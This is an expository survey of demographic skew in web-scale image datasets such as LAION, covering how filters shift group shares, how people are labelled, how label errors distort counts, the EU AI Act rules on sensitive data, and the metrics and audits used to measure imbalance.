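Developers of image generators often want attractive pictures as well as accurate captions. Many use the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores images for visual appeal. Of the English-captioned images in LAION-5B, about 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Because so few images pass that cut-off, even a slight tendency to score images of some groups higher could considerably change the demographic mix.

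Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the captions above and below that cut-off. Captions mentioning women appeared above it more often than chance would predict, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. The high-scoring set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and none with "non-binary". Captions mentioning Asian or African people were more likely to be above the cut-off than those mentioning Europeans, although this may be because people seldom mention that someone in a picture is white.

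The aesthetic predictor appears to favor women, while the CLIP filter had the opposite effect on faces. The two results are not directly comparable because captions that mention women also passed the CLIP filter at a high rate. Captions alone therefore cannot show whether aesthetic filtering raises women's share of the people pictured.

An aesthetics predictor's preference for certain groups could come from the people themselves or from how photographers tend to present them. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested one possible cause, skin tone, by lightening and darkening the skin in 210 real photographs while leaving the rest unchanged. The predictor generally scored the original above both the lighter and darker versions, with a slight preference for lighter skin (an asymmetry of +0.032). The same test on computer-generated faces had shown a much stronger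 preference for darker skin (−0.211), so testing only synthetic faces would have been badly misleading.

Skin tone alone therefore seems to have little effect on this score. But the predictor could still favour some ethnic groups, because changing the lightness of someone's skin does not change their hair or facial features. In an audit that Xu summarises, two other scoring models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White subjects highest in matched sets of images.

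### Filters that keep more varied images

The simplest way to keep more varied images is to stop discarding those with non-English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects performance by training CLIP-style models on 10 billion image-text pairs each. They tested the models on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and on landmarks from 84 countries.

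| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Landmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| All languages | 66.8% | 46.2% |
| All languages, translated into English | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Translated data, then English only for the last sixth of training | 70.3% | 45.9% |

Finishing training on English data removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, but also more than half of the gain on landmarks. Training on translated data also helped the model recognize household objects from poorer homes. The gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest households was 32.5 percentage points for the English-only model and 27.4 for the model trained on translated data.

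Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested the CLIP filter separately from the language filter by comparing 5 billion English pairs that CLIP had selected with 5 billion chosen at random. After training on 1 billion examples, the ImageNet error was 3.5 points lower with the filtered data. After 30 billion, the filter still helped with matching images to captions, but its ImageNet advantage was only 0.4 points, and the error on household objects from around the world was 2.1 points higher than with the random data.

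Models trained on raw web data tend to label random ImageNet pictures "male" rather than "female", but this bias was smaller with the CLIP-filtered data, with a disparity of 14 against 31 for the random sample. This does not contradict the finding that the filter removes more images of women, because the measure describes how a model assigns labels, often to pictures with nobody in them. The result does show that a dataset's makeup is an unreliable guide to a model's gender associations.

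Another option is to translate the captions before scoring them. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated all captions in a pool of 128 million pairs into English, then applied a similarity filter. Pairs with originally non-English captions went from a minority to a majority of the best-scoring pairs. With the same number of training images, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, and accuracy on everyday objects in the worst-performing world region rose from 68.8% to 70.9%. Combining the two filtered sets, one with original captions and one with translated captions, raised these figures to 33.6% and 72.5%.

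The improvement came from choosing different images. When the researchers translated the captions but kept the images the original filter had selected, ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.4%. In this experiment, keeping more varied images did not lower accuracy on the standard benchmark, though translating the captions required extra computing.

Some quality filters are not worth using. *FineVision* (2025) reports that training on data filtered by quality ratings from a prompted model generally did no better than training on the full dataset.

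These tests mostly measure how well models recognise objects and places, so they do not show that the filters would keep more older women, for example. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* suggests a more direct approach, filtering different subgroups to different degrees, but does not test it. If a developer kept the top 30% of the male images and the top 30% of the female images in CommonPool, the male-to-female ratio would stay at 1.42 instead of rising to 1.64. The original skew would remain, however, and the developer would first have to assign a group to every person pictured.

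## How people in images are assigned to groups

To measure or correct a demographic skew, a developer needs to know which group each person pictured belongs to. Web images rarely come with this information, so the developer has to get it from the people themselves, from human annotators, or from an automatic classifier. People can state their own identity, while annotators and classifiers can only judge appearance.

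### Asking the people pictured

Only self-reported labels can capture an identity that doesn't show in a photograph. Sony AI collected them for its dataset FHIBE, but doing so requires contacting every person pictured, which is impractical for a web crawl with billions of images.

The answers also depend on the categories offered. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One noted that race does not manifest in the same way in a South Asian country as in America, so a questionnaire written for Americans may work badly there.

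For some questions, self-reported ethnicity is the wrong label. Whether a camera underexposes a face depends on the person's skin, whatever ethnicity they report.

### Human annotators

Yang and colleagues paid online workers to label perceived gender, skin colour and age in 13,900 ImageNet pictures, 100 from each of 139 categories of people. Workers could choose male, female or unsure for gender, and light, medium or dark for skin. The age bands were under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65 and over 65. A label counted only if at least two workers, and at least half of those who had seen the picture, agreed on it. Two workers were enough to settle 70.8% of the pictures, and four were enough for 97.3%.

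On average, 6.2% of the images in a category had the label "dark". Exceptions included rappers (66.4%), first ladies (51.9%) and basketball players (34.5%). The share for first ladies was high because most of the pictures showed Michelle Obama.

This exercise took 109,545 judgements, or about eight per picture. At that rate, labelling all of the roughly 1.2 million images in ImageNet's "person" categories would take more than nine million judgements.

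Taking a majority vote among annotators removes some mistakes. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But annotators often make the same mistakes, and if all three take a woman with short hair for a man, voting doesn't correct the error. One of the curators who spoke to Zhao and colleagues warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. A more varied group of annotators might help, but curators found it hard to recruit one. Some countries may forbid employers to ask about the relevant personal attributes, and labelling companies may refuse to disclose who their workers are.

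### Automatic classifiers

A classifier can label millions of faces cheaply, but it learned from other labelled images, which may also be skewed. A classifier trained on few images of older women may mislabel many of them, so an audit that uses it could miscount them. Yang and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem, and for the same reason they had workers rather than a face detector find the people to label.

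Classifier accuracy depends heavily on the attribute. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) tested classifiers on a sample of the celebrity dataset CelebA and on 10,000 computer-generated faces. The gender classifier agreed with human annotators on 97.17% of the CelebA faces and 94.46% of the generated ones. The skin-type classifier reached 76% on the generated faces but never exceeded 65% on CelebA. They had no true ages, so they compared the age bands assigned by two classifiers, which agreed on only 72.77% of the generated faces.

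### Scales for skin

Dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Lafargue and colleagues give these descriptions and rough world shares:

| Type | Typical appearance | Reaction to sun | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very fair skin, freckles, blond or red hair | Always burns, does not tan | 2–5% |
| II | Very fair skin, light eyes, blond or light brown hair | Often burns, tans a little | 10–20% |
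| III | Fair skin, blond or light brown hair | Burns to varying degrees, tans gradually | 20–30% |
| IV | Olive skin, dark eyes, brown or black hair | Rarely burns, tans quickly | 25–35% |
| V | Dark skin, eyes and hair | Rarely burns, tans quickly | 15–25% |
| VI | Black skin and hair | Rarely burns | 10–15% |

A photograph does not show how easily someone burns, so annotators have to guess a person's skin type from their skin, hair and eyes. Lafargue and colleagues merged types III and IV because their three non-expert annotators rarely all agreed on which of the two a face was.

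The individual typology angle (ITA) uses only the colour of the skin in the image. Software finds the skin and measures its lightness, *L*\*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its yellowness, *b*\*. The angle in degrees is

ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180/π

Lighter skin has a higher angle. Skin with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 18 scores 48°, while skin with a lightness of 40 and a yellowness of 15 scores −34°. The measure is objective but sensitive to lighting. If a brighter lamp raised the darker skin's lightness from 40 to 48 and left the yellowness unchanged, the angle would rise to −8°.

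The two scales are strongly related, but one angle can correspond to several Fitzpatrick types. Lafargue and colleagues found people whose skin was light enough for type I but whose dark hair and eyes put them in type II. They also found a type VI face with an angle more typical of type V, perhaps because the picture was very bright.

The Monk Skin Tone Scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, is a palette of 10 shades. An annotator picks the shade closest to a person's skin, without guessing how easily that person sunburns. Lafargue and colleagues preferred the Fitzpatrick scale for audits because having 10 shades makes it harder to separate people into groups.

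None of these scales measures ethnicity. Type V is common in South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, so a dataset could reach its target for type V with North Africans alone and contain no South Asians. People of one ethnicity can also have different skin types. Some researchers, including Yang and colleagues, have used skin colour as a stand-in for race because it is easier to see, but a dataset with balanced skin tones may still be ethnically skewed.

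### How label errors distort a group's share

The effect of label errors on a group's apparent size depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of the group's members whom the labeller places in the group. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom the labeller correctly leaves out. The observed share combines the members who were found with the outsiders who were wrongly included:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

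Suppose 38% of the people in a dataset are women, and a classifier labels 92% of women and 98% of men correctly. Of 10,000 people, 3,800 are women, and the classifier finds 3,496 of them. It also labels 124 of the 6,200 men as women. The observed share is therefore 3,620 in 10,000:

0.38 × 0.92 + 0.62 × 0.02 = 0.362

The dataset appears to be 36.2% women, which overstates the shortage by 1.8 percentage points.

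A classifier's overall accuracy is not enough to determine the size or direction of this error. The classifier in the example is right 95.7% of the time. Another classifier, with 95.7% accuracy for both women and men, would give women's share as 39.0%, which is too high, because there are more men and so more of them would be mislabeled.

The distortion can be much larger for small groups. If 2% of the people in a dataset are over 60, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them and 97% of everyone else, it will label 4.7% of the people as over 60. That is more than twice the real share, and most of the people labelled over 60 are younger. A developer who duplicated those images to give older people more weight would mostly be duplicating pictures of younger people.

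### Recovering the true share

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

true share = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.362 − 0.02) / 0.90 = 0.38, which recovers the 38%. This correction fixes only the total and does not identify the mislabelled images.

The correction works only if it uses the classifier's error rates on the dataset being corrected. Developers often take these rates from a published test, but a classifier may do worse on blurrier pictures, or on a dataset with more people from groups it often misclassifies. The gender classifier that Lafargue and colleagues tested made errors on 2.8% of CelebA faces but 5.5% of generated ones.

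Classifier errors can greatly affect the estimated share of women in a dataset. Correcting Dulhanty and Wong's count for the ImageNet challenge set with error rates from a separate test set gives a female share of about 43.5%. The classifier recognised 88% of the women in that test set. If it recognised only 80% of the women in ImageNet, the true share would be 48.2%, whereas a rate of 95% would put it at 40.1%. Error rates from a different test set therefore leave it unclear whether ImageNet's gender gap is large or quite small.

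A developer can avoid this problem by having people label a random sample of the same dataset and comparing their labels with the classifier's. Lafargue and colleagues designed an audit that needs between 100 and 1,000 such labels. To test whether a group's share differs from a target, they replace a proportion of the automatic labels, equal to the classifier's error rate, with random ones drawn from the target distribution. They repeat this many times and take the median p-value. This raised the number of tests that found no significant skew from 6 to 20 out of 135.

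Lafargue and colleagues also tested whether men and women in the same dataset differed in age and skin type. Allowing for label errors changed 88 of the 126 results, 84 of them towards less of a difference. They acknowledge that this second test, which allows for label errors, is lenient, and say they don't want false alarms to discourage people from using it. An audit of this kind that finds no difference is therefore only weak evidence that a dataset is balanced.

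### Cleaning the IMDB face labels

Wrong labels also affect the models trained on them. An early attempt to remove such labels, in 2018, involved IMDB, a dataset of pictures from the film database's profiles of 100,000 popular actors. Its makers had assumed that when a picture on an actor's profile showed only one face, it was the actor's. Often it was a co-star's, so the picture was labeled with the wrong gender and date of birth. Some photographs were dated before the actor was born.

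Alvi and colleagues ran 150,000 of these images through Microsoft's Azure Face service, which estimated each person's gender and age. They dropped every image for which the Azure and IMDB gender labels differed, then those for which the two ages differed by more than 10 years. This left 60,000 images. A gender classifier trained on the original images scored 75%, and one trained on the cleaned images scored 99%.

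Much of this gain may come from an easier test. Alvi and colleagues held back 20% of the images for testing, so the second classifier was tested on cleansed images as well as trained on them. Wrong test labels lower even a good model's score. A classifier that judges 95% of faces correctly scores only 77% if a random 20% of the test labels are wrong. The cleansing also removed faces that Azure had misjudged, which were probably harder for other classifiers too. A fairer comparison would have tested both models on the same images, with labels checked by hand.

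Dropping images when the two sources disagree can also introduce a new skew, because it removes correctly labelled images wherever the second source is wrong. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's gender classifier misclassified about a fifth of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men. If Azure made similar errors on IMDB, the gender check would have removed correctly labelled pictures of darker-skinned women more often than those of lighter-skinned men. Alvi and colleagues did not report how many images each ethnic group lost. The cleansing left the age gap between women and men in place.

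Gender classifiers have improved since then, but the age check would still take a lot of work. Lafargue and colleagues compared two age classifiers in 2025 and found that they disagreed on more than a quarter of the generated faces. Some of those disagreements may have been small, because the classifiers used age bands and two similar estimates can fall in different bands.

### Objections to labelling by appearance

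The main objection to inferring gender or ethnicity from a photograph is that appearance does not determine either. Someone's gender identity may differ from how they look to a stranger, and ethnic categories vary between countries. The curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed struggled to design fair categories because they saw categorising people as inherently unfair. Two said that the usual male-or-female coding in medical data erases many gender identities, but curators felt they had to use such schemes for practical reasons.

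Statistical correction cannot recover the share of a group for which the classifier has no category. A classifier that offers only "male" and "female" never labels anyone non-binary, so its sensitivity for non-binary people is 0% and its specificity is 100%. The denominator of the correction formula is then 0, which leaves the result undefined.

Labels can also harm the people in the pictures. Yang and colleagues note that a wrong gender, skin colour or age label can cause them significant distress. Correct labels are risky too, because someone could use faces sorted by ethnicity to build a system that singles people out.

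Nobody can find a skew without labels. Yang and colleagues needed the workers' judgements to find how few of the people in ImageNet's categories had dark skin. Imperfect labels can still give a useful estimate of a group's share, particularly if the developer has measured their error rates. Labels of perceived gender or skin tone may be more useful than self-reported identity for explaining a model's errors, because the model, like the labeller, has only the image to work from.

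The objections apply more strongly to publishing labels for individuals than to using them to count groups. Yang and colleagues decided not to release their labels and instead proposed a web tool that would use them internally to return a balanced selection of images. Users might guess that the omitted images showed the larger group, so the tool would also leave out 10% of the images of the smallest group. However, outside researchers could not use the labels to measure a model's error rate for each group.

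### European Union law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in biometrics and employment. Article 10 currently requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures against any biases they find, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used.

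These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Checking for ethnic bias can require data that EU privacy law normally forbids developers to process. The restriction covers "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not gender or age. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception that let developers collect sensitive data to meet their duty to check for bias (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader exception, Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting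 the rules of AI*.

Article 4a also covers developers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems. It permits them to check for bias with sensitive data but does not oblige them to do so. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The developer puts technical limits on re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
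- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test of mere necessity. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026. The Council and the European Parliament then restored the stricter wording.

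If a developer processes ethnicity labels under this exception, the conditions make it difficult to publish them with the dataset. A developer who deletes the labels after correcting a bias would also need to create new ones to check a later version of the data.

A separate rule, Article 5(1)(g), bans AI systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, among other sensitive characteristics. Without its exemption for labelling and filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, the rule could have outlawed the automatic labelling of faces by ethnicity. The Commission's guidelines, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* (2025) describes as non-binding, apply the exemption to work that makes datasets more representative. The ban does not cover sorting people by skin colour alone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

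The exemption covers only lawfully acquired images, and a developer who has copied faces from the web may find it hard to show that they were acquired lawfully. Privacy law also applies, and the Future of Privacy Forum argues that regulators still need to clarify how it interacts with the ban.

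## How imbalance is measured

A developer with a group label for every face can compare each group's share of the images with a target distribution. The size of the imbalance depends on the target, on how finely the developer divides people into groups, and on the formula. An invented dataset of 10,000 faces illustrates all three:

| | Under 60 | Over 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,400 | 800 | 6,200 |
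| Women | 3,600 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

### The choice of target

Developers usually aim for equal shares, for each group's share of a population, or for its share of the people on whom the system will be used. The same dataset can meet one of these targets and fail another. People over 60 make up 10% of the invented dataset, which compares with three possible targets as follows:

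| Target | Target share over 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the two age bands | 50% | 40 points too low |
| Population of a country where one person in ten is over 60 | 10% | Exact match |
| Patients of a hearing clinic, 70% of them over 60 | 70% | 60 points too low |

Matching the dataset to the user population makes sense if the aim is a low average error, because each group then counts in training as much as it will in use. But a group that makes up 2% of users gets only 2% of the images, which may be too few to learn from. Equal shares avoid this problem. They also suit test sets, because each group's error rate is then measured on the same number of faces. The EU AI Act's requirement for representative data is closest to matching the user population.

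Whether groups have equal shares also depends on how the developer defines them. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023), in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, scored 60 datasets using ten age bands, from 0 to 3 up to 71 to 100. For these bands to have equal shares, a dataset would need as many pictures of children under four as of people over 70. Mittal and colleagues assumed that a balanced dataset is the fairest, but acknowledged that this was a simplification and that such a dataset may often not be ideal.

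How imbalanced a dataset appears depends on the target it is compared with. Lafargue and colleagues audited a dataset of computer-generated faces whose makers had aimed for almost equal numbers of Caucasian, Asian, Hispanic and Black faces. For every skin type except V, the share in the dataset differed significantly from the share in the world population.

### Measures of representation imbalance

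The simplest measure is the largest gap between a group's actual share and its target share. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define it for any target, because the right one varies with the context:

representation imbalance = max |target share − actual share|

The invented dataset scores |0.50 − 0.62| = 0.12 when compared with equal gender shares, and |0.25 − 0.54| = 0.29 when compared with equal shares of the four groups defined by gender and age.

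The 0.29 comes from the surplus of men under 60. The shortage of women over 60 is a smaller gap, 0.23, so it has no effect on the score. Replacing all 200 women over 60 with men over 60 would leave the score at 0.29.

Dividing by the target gives more weight to scarce groups. The diversity loss, one of the measures that Lafargue and colleagues review, is 1 minus the lowest ratio of actual to target share. For the four groups it is 1 − 0.02/0.25 = 0.92, and it would reach 1 if a group were absent. But it depends only on the group with the lowest ratio, so dividing the other 9,800 faces evenly among the remaining groups would not change it.

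Entropy takes every group into account. For group shares *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, it is

*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the group of a randomly chosen face. It is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of groups, when all groups are the same size. The invented dataset has an entropy of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.39 for four groups, so its normalised entropy is 0.71. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of groups, here 2.67, which means the dataset is about as diverse as one with 2.67 equally large groups.

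*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) compared ten measures of representation imbalance on 20 facial expression datasets. Most of the measures ranked the datasets in a similar order. The paper recommends using the effective number of groups, or a similar measure, together with a normalised entropy.

Their version of normalised entropy divides by the logarithm of the number of groups present, not the number that should be present. This can make a dataset look better when a group disappears, as happens if men over 60 replace the women over 60:

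| Measure, four groups | Original dataset | No women over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from equal shares | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Diversity loss | 0.92 | 1 |
| Effective number of groups | 2.67 | 2.54 |
| Entropy divided by ln 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of groups present | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Share of the largest group | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Largest group divided by smallest | 27 | Infinite, or 5.4 if empty groups are ignored |

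Even the effective number of groups falls only slightly, because women over 60 had contributed little to the entropy. This measure is useful for summarizing overall variety but poor at detecting a missing group.

The ratio of the largest group to the smallest, often called the imbalance ratio, is very sensitive to the size of the smallest group but does not reflect the sizes of the groups in between. It is also badly misleading if the calculation leaves out empty groups. JAFFE, a set of 213 pictures of ten Japanese women, then appears perfectly balanced by gender, because women are counted as both the largest and the smallest group.

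### Measures of association imbalance

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measure association imbalance by comparing how often a label applies to members of a group and to everyone else:

association imbalance = max |share of the group with the label − share of everyone else with the label|

The maximum is taken over all groups and labels. The label is usually an occupation or an object, but it can also be another demographic attribute. In the invented dataset, 12.9% of men and 5.3% of women are over 60, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

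The measured association between gender and age depends on which attribute is used to group people. Women make up 40% of the people under 60 but only 20% of those over 60, a difference of 20 points. Grouping the same people by gender and comparing the shares over 60 can give a different gap, so a report of an association has to state which attribute defines the groups.

A difference in percentage points can understate the association between a demographic group and a rare label. If 0.4% of the men and 0.1% of the women in a dataset appear as pilots, the difference is only 0.3 points, but men are four times as likely to be shown in that role.

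Cramér's V gives the same result in either direction. It starts from the number of faces each combination would have if the two attributes were unrelated. Women are 38% of the dataset and people over 60 are 10%, so the expected number of women over 60 is 0.38 × 0.10 × 10,000 = 380. The statistic χ² adds up (actual − expected)² / expected over all the combinations, which here gives 152.8. For *n* images, Cramér's V is

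*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × *m*))

where *m* is one less than the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. The invented dataset scores 0.12, which is a medium association by the thresholds that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use.

Ducher's Z measures whether a particular combination is too rare or too common, which Cramér's V does not. It ranges from −1 to 1. For a combination that is rarer than expected and could be absent altogether, Z is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the expected number. The dataset has 200 women over 60, but its overall gender and age shares predict 380, so Z is (200 − 380) / 380 = −0.47, meaning there are 47% fewer than expected.

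A measure based on mutual information gives less intuitive scores than Ducher's Z. In the facial-expression dataset FER+, no people over 70 were labelled "disgust" and very few were labelled "fear". Both measures scored the missing combination −1, but the mutual-information measure scored the rare one −0.22, while Ducher's Z scored it −0.9.

A dataset can have little of one form of imbalance and a lot of the other. In the 2023 comparison, datasets of photographs taken in laboratories had the most skewed shares of age and ethnic groups, but most had very little association between group and expression because each volunteer usually posed every expression. Datasets collected from the internet had more even group shares but stronger associations, especially between gender and expression.

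None of these measures can detect an association with something that nobody labelled, such as whether people were in kitchens or offices.

### Why balanced attributes can hide an empty group

Balancing gender and age separately does not balance their combinations. Consider another set of 10,000 faces:

| | Under 60 | Over 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Women | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
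| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Gender and age are each perfectly balanced, with a largest deviation from equal shares of 0. But women over 60 make up only 1% of the dataset, half their share in the original example. Checking the four gender and age groups reveals the problem, with a largest deviation of 0.24 and an effective number of groups of 2.2. Checking for an association between gender and age also reveals it, because 98% of the men and 2% of the women are over 60.

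The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two genders, nine age bands and seven ethnic groups make 126 intersectional groups. If 10,000 faces were divided equally, each group would have about 79. In a skewed dataset of the same size, many groups would have only a handful of faces or none.

### Sampling error in small groups

A developer who counts every image has no sampling error in the group shares, although the labels may still be wrong. Auditors of very large datasets usually label only a random sample. For a group with share *p* in a sample of *n* faces, the 95% margin of error is approximately

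±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose auditors label 500 faces from the invented dataset and happen to find the true shares. They would estimate men's share at 62%, give or take 4.3 points, which is precise enough to establish that men are the majority. They would estimate the share of women over 60 at 2%, give or take 1.2 points, so they could only place it between about 0.8% and 3.2%. If they labelled only 100 faces, they would have a 13% chance of finding no women over 60.

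The association between gender and age is also uncertain. With 500 faces, the difference of 7.6 points has a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 12.5. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For the sample of 500, that is 2.7 points. With 100 faces, the interval would include zero, so the score would be 0 even though the association exists in the dataset.

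Small test groups cause the same difficulty when researchers compare a model's decisions across groups. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how extreme a group's results must be to be statistically significant. If a classifier gives a negative decision to 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six negative decisions. If it gives one to 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative decisions. The researchers object to applying one fixed threshold to every group because it treats a gap among 10 people the same as a gap among 10,000.

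Significance tests have drawbacks too. An auditor who tests 189 groups at the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of tests should expect about nine false alarms, even if every group matches its target. In a very large sample, even trivial differences become statistically significant. A share of 50.1% women among 10 million faces differs significantly from half, but the difference is too small to matter for training. Auditors can avoid both problems by reporting each group's count and its gap from the target, with a confidence interval.

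### Audits of Re-LAION

In *Facial Demography Analysis of the LAION Dataset*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2025) audited the English-captioned part of Re-LAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B released in August 2024 with known links to suspected child sexual abuse material removed (LAION, 2024). They took a random sample of 500,000 image links, ran a face detector on the images and used the classifier FairFace to estimate the age, gender and race of more than 37,000 faces. White people and people aged 20 to 29 were heavily over-represented. Among groups that combine these attributes, women over 30 and non-White infants were under-represented.

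The same researchers extended the audit in *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), adding images with captions in other languages and a second classifier, DeepFace. They started with 1,004,277 links, retrieved 464,161 images and analysed 79,902 faces. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces, whereas an equal share for each of the six racial categories would be about 17%. The subset with captions in other languages was slightly more racially diverse and included more older people, but was also more male.

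The two classifiers agreed on the direction of the main skews but not on their size:

| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Men's share of faces | 57–61% | Over 70% |
| Ages at which women are over-represented | Under 30 | Under 40 |
| Black women, given the overall gender and race shares | Slightly over-represented | Under-represented |

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculated a margin of sampling error of at most 0.51 percentage points for shares in the English part. The classifiers' estimates of men's share differ by at least nine points, so a larger sample would do little to establish the true share. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in an entire dataset, which removes sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes.

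The intersectional results have narrow 95% intervals. With FairFace's labels, Ducher's Z was 0.35 for women aged 20 to 29 (0.34 to 0.35) and −0.32 for Middle Eastern women (−0.34 to −0.30). These intervals cover only sampling error. The researchers excluded groups that made up less than 1% of the faces because their scores were unreliable.

The audit also found that men were over-represented among faces labelled angry (*Z* = 0.42) and women among those labelled happy (*Z* = 0.19). Part of this skew could come from the expression classifier, which was right on only 66.4% of its test images and may have learned the same stereotypes.

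More than half of the links failed to produce an image. If pictures of some groups disappear from the web faster than pictures of others, the surviving images could have a different demographic mix from the ones developers downloaded when the dataset was new.

### Audits of face datasets

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) audits five datasets used to train gender classifiers. It adapts two scores from Mittal and colleagues. Inclusivity is the share of the expected categories that appear in the dataset, averaged over age, gender and race. Diversity is the size of the smallest intersectional group divided by that of the largest.

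With two genders and two age bands, the invented dataset would have a perfect inclusivity score of 1, because every category has at least the one photograph needed to count. Its diversity score would be only 200 / 5,400 = 0.037.

The diversity score becomes hard to interpret when there are many groups. Bahiru and colleagues refer to 189 intersections of age, race and gender, although the categories they list (three genders, nine races and ten age bands) would make 270. With either number, a single empty group reduces the score to 0, so a dataset missing one group would score the same as one missing a hundred.

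All five datasets under-represented some intersectional groups. UTKFace and FairFace (a dataset with the same name as the classifier) scored best. According to Bahiru and colleagues, even these two lacked some age bands, such as 0–2 and over 70, and some racial groups, notably Southeast Asians. This finding is doubtful for FairFace, whose standard categories include both of those age bands and Southeast Asians. The researchers then built a more balanced dataset, BalancedFace.

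Skin tone is skewed even in datasets built to test fairness. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of several widely used face datasets on the ten-shade Monk scale, with a target of 10% for each shade. FairFace and FACET, another dataset for fairness testing, had a reasonable share of shades 3 to 5. None of the datasets had a substantial share of shades 6 to 10, the darker half of the scale.

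The classifier used in this audit assigned the correct shade to only 43% of the faces in its main test and 27% of those in FACET, and was within one shade for 87% and 70% respectively. Exact shares for individual shades are therefore unreliable, and some faces of shade 6 may have been counted as shade 5. Such errors are less likely to explain a shortage across the whole darker half of the scale.

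### Testing a dataset against its target

Lafargue and colleagues used two tests in their audit, which allows for label errors. The parity test compared the distribution of one attribute with a target. The target was half men and half women for gender, and world population shares for age and skin type. The equal representation test compared the ages and skin types of men and women within a dataset. They ran three statistical tests for each comparison and reported a difference if at least two were significant.

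They applied both to the computer-generated faces and to a random sample of 1,500 faces from CelebA. The gender shares of both datasets differed significantly from half. In CelebA, the shares of people in their forties and fifties matched the world population, but the shares of most other age bands differed significantly.

The second test found a large association between gender and age in CelebA, where 73% of the women and 36% of the men were in their twenties. The generated faces had no such association, but their gender was associated with skin type. Women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have type I skin, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have type VI.

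The CelebA sample produced a much larger ratio for type I skin, which was 12.5 times as common among men as among women. Since 52% of the men had type II skin, at most 48% had type I, so fewer than 4% of the women did. The ratio therefore depends on a small number of women, and labeling a few women differently could change it considerably.

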